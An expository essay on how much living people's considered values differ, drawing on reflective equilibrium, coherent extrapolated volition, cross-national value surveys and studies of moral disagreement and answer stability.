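# How far the considered values of living people differ, and how much population ethics adds

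## What it means for considered values to differ

Moral disagreement is disagreement about what is right, what is good, or what kind of world would be worth having. Some of it comes from different beliefs about the facts, some from confused thinking, and some from caring about different things. Suppose Ruth wants the law to permit euthanasia, which is ending a patient's life at their request to stop their suffering, and Daniel wants the law to forbid it. Their disagreement could have any of these causes.

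Daniel and Ruth may disagree only about a prediction. Daniel expects that once euthanasia is legal, relatives and hospitals will press old people to ask for it, while Ruth expects safeguards to prevent this. Good records from places that permit euthanasia could then settle the disagreement. Or Daniel may not have thought his views through. He says that a doctor must never bring about a patient's death, yet he approves when a doctor switches off a ventilator because the patient asks. If he considered how the two views fit together, he might find a distinction that lets him keep both, or he might give one up and perhaps agree with Ruth. Or both may know the facts, have thought hard, and still disagree. Hospital records could not settle their disagreement if Daniel holds that a human life has a worth that the person living it cannot waive, while Ruth cares only about how the life goes for that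 person.

A person's considered values are what that person would care about for its own sake after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. Ruth and Daniel differ in their considered values only if they would still disagree after doing both. Caring about something for its own sake and thinking carefully about what one cares about both need some explaining.

### Ends and means

Philosophers say that a thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions. Someone asked why it is good to help people in need might answer that it meets their needs, and that this is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If the questions continue, the speaker can eventually say only that something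 just is good, and that is what they value intrinsically.

People differ in what they value for its own sake. For hedonists, it is only pleasure and the absence of pain. The philosopher William Frankena drew up a much longer list that includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, a just distribution of goods, adventure and a good reputation. Welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it, is a separate idea. A villain's good health is good for the villain, but one can accept this while denying that it makes the world any better. Philosophers also dispute whether things have intrinsic value regardless of what anyone thinks of them. We can compare people's values without settling that dispute, because the comparison depends only on what each person values for its own sake.

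The distinction matters because people with different ends often want the same means. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, argues that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help with almost any set of goals, and calls this "an objectivity of means, not of ends". Ruth and Daniel would both like honest doctors and well-run hospitals, but this is weak evidence that they have the same ends.

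### Thinking carefully

The usual account of careful moral thinking comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who set it out in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes his method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with considered judgments, the moral judgments they make when well informed, calm, and without a personal stake in the answer. They then look for general principles that would account for those judgments, and where a principle and a judgment clash, they revise one of them. Daniel's principle about doctors, for example, clashes with his judgment about the ventilator. He can narrow the principle so that it covers only lethal injections, or he can decide that he was wrong about the ventilator. He keeps making such revisions until his principles and judgments fit together, a state called reflective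 equilibrium. His considered values are the ones he would hold at that point.

In a narrow equilibrium, Daniel has only made the opinions he started with more consistent. Rawls preferred a wide equilibrium, for which a person weighs every principle that might plausibly fit, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and may end up with a radically different outlook. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete this process. So nobody can observe a person's considered values directly, and any claim about them is an estimate of where a process that no one has finished would end.

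Two people can follow the method faithfully and reach different conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed retracing their reasoning to see whether they started from different judgments, adjusted them differently, or considered different principles. At each point where they diverged, both can ask whether they would still decide as they did. The difference may shrink if either would now decide otherwise, but it remains if neither would. Rawls also allowed that one person might have several possible equilibria, depending on their initial judgments or the course of their reflection. This complicates comparing Ruth with Daniel, because Daniel may have no single set of considered values.

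### Spread, muddle and distance

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) arrived at a similar idea from the engineering problem of what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than people. He thought that neither its programmers' moral principles nor people's present wishes would do. He proposed that the machine work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish to be, and had developed further in one another's company.

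In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Another example concerns the wish to be a better person. Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by the decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

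To describe how such an extrapolation can go wrong, Yudkowsky introduced three quantities:

- **Spread** is the unpredictability of one person's extrapolated wishes. If Daniel would end up accepting euthanasia with a probability of 30%, depending on which arguments he happened to meet first, his volition on the matter has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who would not want a banana after getting one, and would complain indignantly about not getting one.
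- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he or she is now. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. At medium distance he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

Divergence is the difference between the values of different people, and it is easily confused with spread, which is uncertainty about what those values would be after reflection. Yudkowsky imagines an extrapolation that gives 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on some proposition. That result has very little uncertainty, yet about a fifth of humanity would not agree. Spread can also be large without divergence. If Ruth and Daniel would each end up on either side of the euthanasia question with even odds, independently of each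 other, then any single imagined run of their reflection has a 50% chance of ending in disagreement, although no stable difference separates them.

Yudkowsky treated agreement between people as a matter of degree, which he called coherence. It rises as more people share a wish, hold it more strongly, or base it on a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people oppose the wish, though muddled opposition counts for less. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore offset a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. He also wanted the machine to require more agreement to steer humanity towards a narrow set of futures than to rule out a narrow set.

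He had described the three quantities as ad hoc from the start, and two days after writing the essay he added the remark "This essay is already obsolete", which he left in the published version. He worried that rules demanding wide agreement would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better, so he moved the rules about coherence out of the core of the design. Arbital's later wiki article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* keeps the main idea and names three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control. It allows for lasting disagreement. In its example, if nearly everyone wanted not to be turned into paperclips by a runaway machine, but people still wanted different pizza toppings, an AI built to this design should prevent the paperclips and not interfere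 with the choice of toppings.

Yudkowsky expected knowledge and better thinking to remove many disagreements, but he accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) likens his procedure to Rawls's and warns against thinking of its result as complete agreement on all issues. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) goes further and rejects the assumption that there is one coherent set of human values to discover. It treats how people who differ can live together as the better question. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. These objections count against giving a machine a single extrapolated will as its goal. They are weaker against the narrower idea of one person's considered values, which does not presuppose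 that different people's values converge. Whether ideal reflection would make them converge is a separate, contested question.

### Three meanings of "far apart"

Even if we knew everyone's considered values, we would still have to define what it means for two people's values to be far apart. The two might give different answers to questions about value, rank ordinary choices differently, or want different worlds if they could have whichever they liked best. People can differ in one of these ways but not another, as an old dispute about pleasure shows.

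A hedonist thinks that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake. The English philosopher G. E. Moore disagreed, and also valued knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. The two would probably agree on most ordinary choices, such as whether a town should spend its money on a hospital or a statue, or whether to fund a cure for a painful disease, because healthy people have more pleasure and also more of the other things Moore valued. But they would disagree about some choices between whole worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore found it absurd that a world containing nothing but pleasure could be better than one with slightly less pleasure and all those other goods, while a consistent hedonist has to say that it is better.

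People can also rank ordinary choices differently when their best worlds are nearly identical. Two health ministers on a tight budget may quarrel for years over whether vaccines or clean water should come first, even though each wants everyone to have both. They disagree only because they cannot afford everything. A survey of their budget priorities would make their values look further apart than they are, while the town's votes would make Moore's and the hedonist's look closer than they are.

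### The value share

For differences between best worlds it helps to have a number. The value share is the fraction of the best attainable value, by one person's lights, that another person's preferred world would deliver. It is a device made for the comparisons that follow here and not an established measure. For two people A and B,

s(A,B) = [V_A(x_B) − V_A(0)] / [V_A(x_A) − V_A(0)]

Here V_A(x) is how good the world x is according to A's considered values. Of all feasible worlds, A likes x_A best and B likes x_B best, and 0 stands for a reference world, such as a universe with nobody in it. The top of the fraction is what A gains over the reference world if B chooses, and the bottom is what A gains if A chooses. The share is 1, its maximum, if A thinks B's favourite world is as good as A's own, and 0 if A thinks B's favourite is no better than the reference world.

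As an invented example, suppose the empty universe is worth 0 to everyone, and each person's own best world is worth 100 to that person. The hedonist finds Moore's favourite world nearly as pleasant as the ideal and gives it 95. Moore finds no knowledge or love in the hedonist's favourite world and gives it 30. The hedonist's share is then 0.95 and Moore's is 0.3. The shares should differ, because the hedonist loses little if Moore decides, while Moore loses a lot if the hedonist does.

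The share also depends on the reference world, so a quoted share means little without it. If the reference is a comfortable continuation of present life, which the hedonist values at 90, Moore's favourite world now gives the hedonist a share of (95 − 90) / (100 − 90), or 0.5, although nobody's values have changed. With a reference world worth 97, the share is about −0.67. A share can also be negative with the empty universe as reference, if B's favourite world contains things that A considers worse than nothing, such as great suffering among creatures that B ignores. For someone who cares only about preventing suffering, no world is better than the empty one, so the denominator is zero and the share is undefined. Calculating a share for such a person requires a different reference world.

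Another limit is that A must be able to say how much better one world is than another, not just which is better, though the unit and zero point of A's scale don't affect the share. This becomes difficult when worlds differ in who lives in them. Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in how many beings exist, or which ones, and the value of the same crowded world can differ greatly under its rival theories. A's valuation also depends on which creatures A believes are sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad, and on how much A thinks their welfare counts.

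The closest published idea to the value share is in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future. *No Easy Eutopia* grades futures by the fraction they achieve of the value of a best feasible future, and counts a future that reaches at least 50% as "mostly-great". The value share also grades by fractions, but it specifies whose values set the grade and whose favourite world is graded. Such fractions are easy to misread, as Fin Moorhouse pointed out in an online exchange, the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one can sound barren, but our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of what a great future could achieve. A could therefore be very glad to live in a world with a low value share.

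## What value surveys find between and within countries

No survey can measure considered values directly, but researchers can ask people what matters to them now. They have done so since the early 1980s, with hundreds of thousands of people in more than a hundred countries. The answers show how values differ before careful thought, and researchers can use them to test the common belief that the deepest differences lie between cultures.

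### How researchers measure values

The most widely used scheme comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review from 2026, found it in 34 articles, more than any other model of values. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguished ten types of value by the goal that each expresses, and examined evidence from 97 samples of people in 44 countries. He arranged the ten in a circle. Neighbouring values go well together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Nine of them fall into four groups:

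- Openness to change covers self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and stimulation (excitement, novelty and challenge).
- Conservation, on the opposite side, covers security, tradition, and conformity, which means holding back impulses that would upset others or break social expectations.
- Self-transcendence covers benevolence, which is care for the people one knows well, and universalism, which is tolerance and concern for all people and for nature.
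- Self-enhancement, opposite self-transcendence, covers achievement (personal success) and power (status, and control over people and resources).

The tenth value is hedonism, which *Values and economic performance across European welfare state regimes* defines as pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself. It lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

In one common questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who finds it important to be rich, and rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends subtracting each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings, which is called centring. Otherwise, someone who rates everything highly would seem to care more about everything. Centred scores measure which values a person puts ahead of others, but not how strongly they care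 overall.

The broader World Values Survey has run seven rounds since 1981, each with new samples of adults in the participating countries. Respondents judge how far acts such as divorce, abortion or cheating on taxes are justifiable, and they pick up to five qualities that children should learn, such as obedience or responsibility. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart condensed the answers into two dimensions, which *World Value Survey Data* describes as the main ways cultures vary. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and personal choice.

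### A shared order of priorities

People in very different countries rank Schwartz's ten values in much the same order. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average rankings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, from schoolteachers in 56 nations and from college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, while power and tradition were near the bottom.

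Averages can hide disagreement, though. A country split evenly between people who revere tradition and people who despise it has the same average as one where everyone is lukewarm. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, therefore looked at how much individuals agree. They used three datasets, each with a different measure of values: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in World Values Survey samples from 62 countries.

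Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values take priority. People everywhere rated values related to autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important, with a high level of consensus. Only the answers about conformity fit the pattern expected if people learn their values from their culture, with agreement within countries and differences between them.

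Fischer and Schwartz examined two effects that might make questionnaires hide real differences, and ruled out both as explanations of their results. First, people may rate themselves against those around them. A Swede who is traditional by Swedish standards might call himself very traditional, while someone with identical views in a more traditional country might not. Second, populations differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale.

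### The share of variation that lies between countries

The usual measure of how much nationality matters is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It divides the variance between countries by the total variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

ICC = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if people within each country give identical answers but countries differ. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) report in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* that a person's country explained on average between 2% and 12% of the variance in Fischer and Schwartz's data.

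Suppose, as an invented example, that people rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 100, the total variance is 400, and the ICC is 0.10. Then the variance between countries is 40 and the variance within them is 360. For two random people from the same country, the expected squared difference is twice the within-country variance, or 720, which gives a typical (root mean square) difference of 26.8 points. For two random people from different countries, it is twice the total variance, or 800, which gives 28.3 points. In general, the typical difference between people from different countries is 1/√(1 − ICC) times the difference between compatriots, so here it is only about 5% larger.

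Studies of personality give similar results. *We are probably more similar* (Stehlík 2025) summarises research by Stackhouse and colleagues in which nationality accounted for 3.1% to 11% of the variance in the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The figure for Hofstede's cultural values was 3.6% to 9.7%, which is more surprising because the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede introduced those values to describe how national cultures differ.

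The share is much larger for some subjects, notably sexuality and religion. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated ICCs for 243 questions from the latest round of the World Values Survey, with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries, and averaged them by subject. The importance of family hardly varied between countries, and the qualities people wanted in children varied little. After seeing the results, Palikot and colleagues suggested that evolution leaves little freedom over whether to care for children but much more over sexual rules, though they did not test this. The last column below applies the factor 1/√(1 − ICC) to each result.

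| Subject | Variance between countries | Extra distance between people from different countries |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's values (Fischer and Schwartz) | 2–12% | 1–7% |
| Big Five personality traits (Stehlík) | 3.1–11% | 2–6% |
| Hofstede's cultural values (Stehlík) | 3.6–9.7% | 2–5% |
| Science and technology (Palikot and colleagues) | 9% | 5% |
| Economy (Palikot and colleagues) | 13% | 7% |
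| Corruption, and migration (Palikot and colleagues) | 17% each | 10% |
| Religion (Palikot and colleagues) | 26% | 16% |
| Sexuality (Palikot and colleagues) | 31% | 20% |

Even for sexuality, more than two thirds of the variance is between people in the same country. But a low ICC doesn't mean that people have similar values. If every country had the same mix of people who disagreed about almost everything, the ICC would be zero. The ICC measures only the share of variance that lies between countries, so the size of the disagreement has to be measured another way.

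Unstable answers also lower the ICC, because they add to the variance within countries. In an 11-year Dutch panel, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* attributed roughly half of the variance in value scores to change within the same person. If half of the within-country variance in the tradition example were such change, the ICC for people's lasting values would be 40 / (40 + 180), or about 0.18 instead of 0.10, so nationality would still account for less than a fifth of the variance.

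### Choices about money

People can rate benevolence highly without giving anything up, so their choices may be better evidence of what they value. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and the readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness. Their Global Preference Survey reached 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together hold about 90% of the world's population.

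They first ran experiments with real money and selected the survey questions that best predicted what people did. To measure altruism, for example, they combined a hypothetical donation decision with a self-rating of willingness to give to good causes, and weighted the donation decision more heavily. They also scaled the sums of money to each country's median household income so that the stakes would feel similar everywhere.

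Average preferences differed considerably between countries. Many of the most patient populations were in Europe or the English-speaking world, and altruism and related traits were particularly strong in much of Asia. Preferences varied even more within countries. In almost all countries, people whose answers were more altruistic were also more likely to donate, volunteer and help strangers.

That makes it harder to dismiss the pattern in the value surveys as a result of people giving answers that have no consequences for them. But most of these preferences are only loosely related to what a person values for its own sake. Patience and caution affect how people pursue almost any end, and Falk and colleagues accept that trust is at least partly a belief about other people. Altruism comes closest to an intrinsic value, and it too varies more within countries than between them.

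### National averages have moved apart

A different analysis of the World Values Survey seems to contradict all this. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, asked whether countries had become more alike between 1981 and 2022. They used the 40 questions about values asked in all seven rounds, with 406,185 respondents from the 76 countries that had taken part more than once. For each question they calculated the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the national averages, which rises when countries move apart.

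Variation between countries rose over time for 27 of the 40 questions. The largest increases were on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. From the first survey round to the last, variation grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience.

Australia and Pakistan were among their examples. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the most recent surveys, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. Their views on divorce differed widely from the start. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Australians began at 0.45 and Pakistanis at 0.10. Australians have since moved to 0.74 and Pakistanis only to 0.15.

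Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong, and both became more accepting of homosexuality. Canada's score rose from 0.49 to 0.74 and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44, which widened the gap by half. Across the whole survey, rich Western countries moved furthest towards tolerance, the averages for Asia and Africa stayed fairly stable, and neighbouring countries became more alike.

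The trend has slowed. On the seven most divergent questions, most of the increase came in the first five rounds, with little after that. Jackson and Medvedev also examined 33 countries with data from the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s, to check whether changes in which countries took part could explain the result. These 33 differed more in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the differences did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. A forty-year trend is in any case weak evidence about where careful reflection would lead, since wealth, migration and politics can change values without anyone thinking harder.

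### Why both findings can hold

National averages can move far apart and still differ little compared with the differences among people within each country. For example, in a group with equal numbers of people from Australia and Pakistan, nationality would have accounted for about 0.5% of the variance in answers about obedience in the first surveys and about 11% in the most recent ones. The other 89% would have been within the two countries.

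The recent percentages also show how often two people drawn at random would disagree, meaning that one names obedience and the other doesn't. An Australian and a Pakistani would disagree 49% of the time. Two Pakistanis would disagree about as often, 50% of the time, because Pakistan is split almost evenly. Two Australians would disagree 30% of the time.

How much disagreement a survey finds also depends on its questions. Schwartz's values are general aims that most people share to some degree, while the questions that drew the most divergent answers are about sex, death and authority. Palikot and colleagues found the largest national differences in this area. A researcher will find more agreement across countries by asking how important independence is than by asking about prostitution.

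For a few questions and pairs of countries, the gap between nations is larger than the disagreement within them. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, measured how much the distributions of two groups' answers overlap. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, the overlap is 2Φ(−d/2), where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Psychologists call a d of 0.8 large, but at that size the distributions still overlap by 69%.

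When 60 countries were compared two at a time on 22 variables, the average overlap was 84%. But on attitudes to sexual and personal matters such as abortion and homosexuality, the overlap between Pakistan and the Netherlands was 6%. The Pakistani average was 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the Dutch average was 6.69. A typical Dutch person and a typical Pakistani differ greatly on these matters, and an average over many countries and topics hides this.

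A small overlap doesn't always mean opposite views. India and Libya overlapped by only 42% on trust in science, although respondents in both countries mostly trusted it. Two countries can also overlap completely while their citizens disagree, if opinion is divided in the same proportions in each.

### Who disagrees with whom inside a country

Disagreement among compatriots mostly doesn't follow familiar lines such as sex or ethnicity. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) used about 200 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, covering 81 countries. They measured the expected squared distance between the answers of two random people in a society, then calculated how much that distance would fall if people met only members of their own group.

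In the latest round, sorting people by sex reduced the distance by 1.3% on average. The reduction was 3.4% for ethnicity, 9.0% for political party and 13.4% for religion. When a computer sorted people into two groups using only their answers, the distance fell by 41.5%.

An algorithm that looks for the best split will find one in almost any data, so the last figure doesn't prove that each society consists of two hostile camps. If a single trait has a bell-shaped distribution, most people are in the middle and there are no camps, yet splitting people at the average still removes 64% of the variance. It is more useful to compare the figure with those for the other groupings, which suggests that one can't infer much about a person's values from their sex or ethnic group.

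Desmet and colleagues found no sign that Americans' values had become more polarised over four decades, as the reduction from the best two-way split stayed at around 40%. But differences between party supporters grew from less than 5% of the total before 2000 to around 15% in the last decade. The parties came to match divisions that already existed, which may be why Americans seem more divided. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend within countries either, as disagreement rose in some and fell in others.

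### What the questions leave out

Societies agree most readily on values stated in general terms. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours, being brave and respecting other people's property. Almost all the judgments they found were favourable. This is good evidence against the idea that cultures make up their moralities from nothing. But two societies that both praise helping relatives and respecting property may still disagree about an official who finds jobs for his cousins, with one expecting it and the other sending him to prison.

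*Human values and value instantiations* (Hanel, 2016) reports that, in a survey of 31 European countries, Turkish respondents valued equal treatment and equal opportunities about as much as respondents elsewhere, with a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. But they were much more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, with a difference of 1.24 standard deviations. By the overlap formula, Turkish responses overlap with those elsewhere by about 98% on equality in general and about 54% on equality at work. Turkish respondents who valued equality more were also slightly more likely to accept giving men priority for jobs.

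Hanel, Maio and colleagues looked for the cause in the examples people connect with a value. They asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe situations in which values such as loyalty or protecting the environment matter. The typical examples differed between the countries. But in a second study, 677 participants could match examples from another country to the right value. So people seem to understand the words in much the same way but think of different examples.

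This makes it hard to say which kind of question is closer to considered values. General questions can hide a conflict over whose equality counts, while specific questions pick up local circumstances and factual beliefs along with values. Someone who wants men to have priority for jobs may think women's interests matter less, or may believe most families depend on a man's wage. The same problem arises with euthanasia, where countries have moved far apart. Ruth and Daniel would give the interviewer different answers, but those answers wouldn't show whether they disagree about the risk of abuse or about the worth of a life.

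People also answer survey questions without time to think or anyone to argue with. The samples can miss groups such as indigenous peoples, and some researchers hope to fill gaps cheaply by having language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, imitate respondents. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared such imitations with real World Values Survey answers from 59 countries. The imitations were less accurate for poorer and less technologically advanced populations.

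Rating scales also don't measure how strong a commitment is beyond their top point. On a six-point scale, someone who would give up every other good to prevent suffering can give the same top rating as someone who merely thinks that kindness is very important. Such answers are too coarse for calculating a value share.

None of Schwartz's ten values concerns how many people should exist, or whether a huge population with modest lives would be better than a small one with excellent lives. Universalism includes care for nature, but a person can care about forests and rivers without thinking that an insect's pain matters. Ruth and Daniel could answer every question on Schwartz's questionnaire identically even if Ruth counts the suffering of trillions of insects and Daniel counts none of it.

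## How much disagreement comes from facts, unstable answers and misperception

Different factual beliefs, such as Daniel's and Ruth's expectations about abuse, can make people's values look further apart than they are. So can unstable answers, if one of them would answer differently next week, and misperception, if Ruth thinks Daniel cares less about suffering than he does.

### Fundamental and derived disagreement

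A moral disagreement is fundamental if it would survive agreement on all the relevant non-moral facts, and derived if it would not. Two people have a derived disagreement about the death penalty if they disagree only because one thinks it deters murder and the other doesn't. People can also reach different conclusions by applying the same principle in different conditions. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, gives infanticide as a possible example. Two societies might both hold that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances, but one might face such circumstances far more often.

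People who agree on the facts may still disagree because they are confused or protecting their own interests, so a fundamental disagreement isn't always a difference in considered values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses "radical" only for disagreement that would persist in the best conditions human inquirers could hope to reach.

Philosophers have looked for such disagreements because they dispute whether moral questions have objectively correct answers. Moral realists, who think they do, often expect well-informed and rational people to converge. Richard Boyd, a realist, claimed in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would remove almost all ordinary moral disagreement. Opponents of realism look for cases that factual beliefs can't explain. We can use these cases without taking a side in the dispute.

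### The Hopi and the culture of honour

Many anthropologists have described what a people approves of without saying which factual beliefs lie behind it. The philosopher Richard Brandt therefore did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them on a string as pets. The children played roughly with the birds, which seldom lived long. One man told Brandt that nobody objected.

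Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this attitude. The Hopi he interviewed did not think that animals cannot feel pain, or that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering. He concluded in 1954 that groups with the same beliefs about a thing can still judge it differently.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objected that every practice has a meaning specific to its culture, so an outsider can't be sure that the two sides are judging the same thing. If she is right, nobody can use fieldwork to show that cultures agree, either. A narrower doubt is that a person may accept that birds feel pain without ever vividly imagining that pain. Brandt could learn from his questions what people believed, but not how much attention they had paid to it.

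Philosophers have argued more about a case from the American South. In 1996 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen proposed that many white southerners belong to a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult with force or lose his reputation. They traced this culture to settlers from herding regions of Britain. Animals are easy to steal, so where the law was weak, a herder was safer if people feared him.

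Nisbett and Cohen supported this with several kinds of evidence:

- In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts.
- Hundreds of employers received a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.
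- In a laboratory, an actor bumped into male students and swore at them. Their level of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85% in southerners and 35% in northerners, compared with about 40% in both groups without the insult.

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that this disagreement would probably survive ideal conditions. Northerners and southerners agree about what counts as an insult. Southerners do not seem to profit from their view, and nothing suggests that either group reasons worse than the other.

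But the evidence may not isolate a difference in values. Fitzpatrick reports that some critics think southerners may agree that violence is wrong, and only forgive it more readily or condemn it less strongly. Southerners and northerners may also disagree about facts. The 2014 article *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* describes Nisbett and Cohen's theory as one in which honour norms work as a deterrent. Suppose a southerner believes that a man who ignores an insult will suffer worse ones, and a northerner believes that ignoring it ends the matter. They could share all their values and still give the insulted man opposite advice. The cortisol results don't help here, because a person could react strongly to an insult either from fear of its consequences or from minding the insult itself.

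Another study that Doris and Plakias used is better on this point, because it measured some of the participants' factual beliefs. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a town where riots will kill many people unless the authorities punish someone for a murder. The authorities don't know who did it, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to call this wrong, and the Chinese students tended to call it right. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

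Fitzpatrick replies that the groups may still share their basic values. The Chinese students tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment, which suggests that they also saw something wrong in it. Both groups may value individual liberty and social harmony but trade them off differently. That might make the case less troubling for a moral realist, but it matters less for comparing people's values, because two people who care about the same goods but trade them off differently will want different things whenever they can't have both.

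Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser found similar evidence in Mexico in 2010. Rural Mayan people in Chiapas did not judge harmful actions to be worse than failures to act that led to the same harm. Urban Mayans living nearby and Western internet users did.

Fitzpatrick's main objection applies to all these cases. People make most moral judgments quickly and without reflection. Some condemn consensual incest between siblings, for example, but can't give any reason. A quick answer doesn't show what someone would think after working towards reflective equilibrium. The cases are good evidence that some disagreement remains when people agree on the most obvious facts, but philosophers chose them for being striking, so they are poor evidence of how common such disagreement is.

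### Asking the same people twice

If someone gives different answers to the same question a week apart, at least one answer is a poor guide to their lasting values. Researchers tested for such changes by giving 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters renamed so that participants would be less likely to remember their first answers.

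The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no relation. On a typical dilemma, 49% of participants changed their rating, by nearly two points on average. About 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other.

Few of these changes seem to have come from new reasons. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had changed a rating before were more likely to change it again, whereas someone who has found a good reason would usually keep the new view. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

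*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral concerns were about as stable as answers to dilemmas, even though the dilemmas are deliberately difficult.

The retest correlation can be used to estimate how far unstable answers exaggerate the differences between people. Suppose that each answer X is the sum of a stable view T and an error E. Suppose also that the error is unrelated to the stable view and to the error on the next occasion. Then

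Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

where Var means variance. Only the stable view connects a person's two answers, so the retest correlation r equals the share of the variance that comes from stable views:

r = Var(T) / Var(X)

Taking square roots gives the standard deviation (SD) of the stable views:

SD(T) = √r × SD(X)

If r is 0.7, the true standard deviation is about 84% of the observed one. For example, if ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, their variance is 4. Stable views contribute 2.8 of this and errors 1.2, so the standard deviation of the stable views is √2.8, or about 1.67 points. The typical distance between two people shrinks in the same proportion. With the British study's correlation of 0.66, the true standard deviation is 81% of the observed one, and even with a correlation of 0.5 it is 71%. So unstable answers make people's views look further apart than they are, but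 most of the measured spread remains after the correction.

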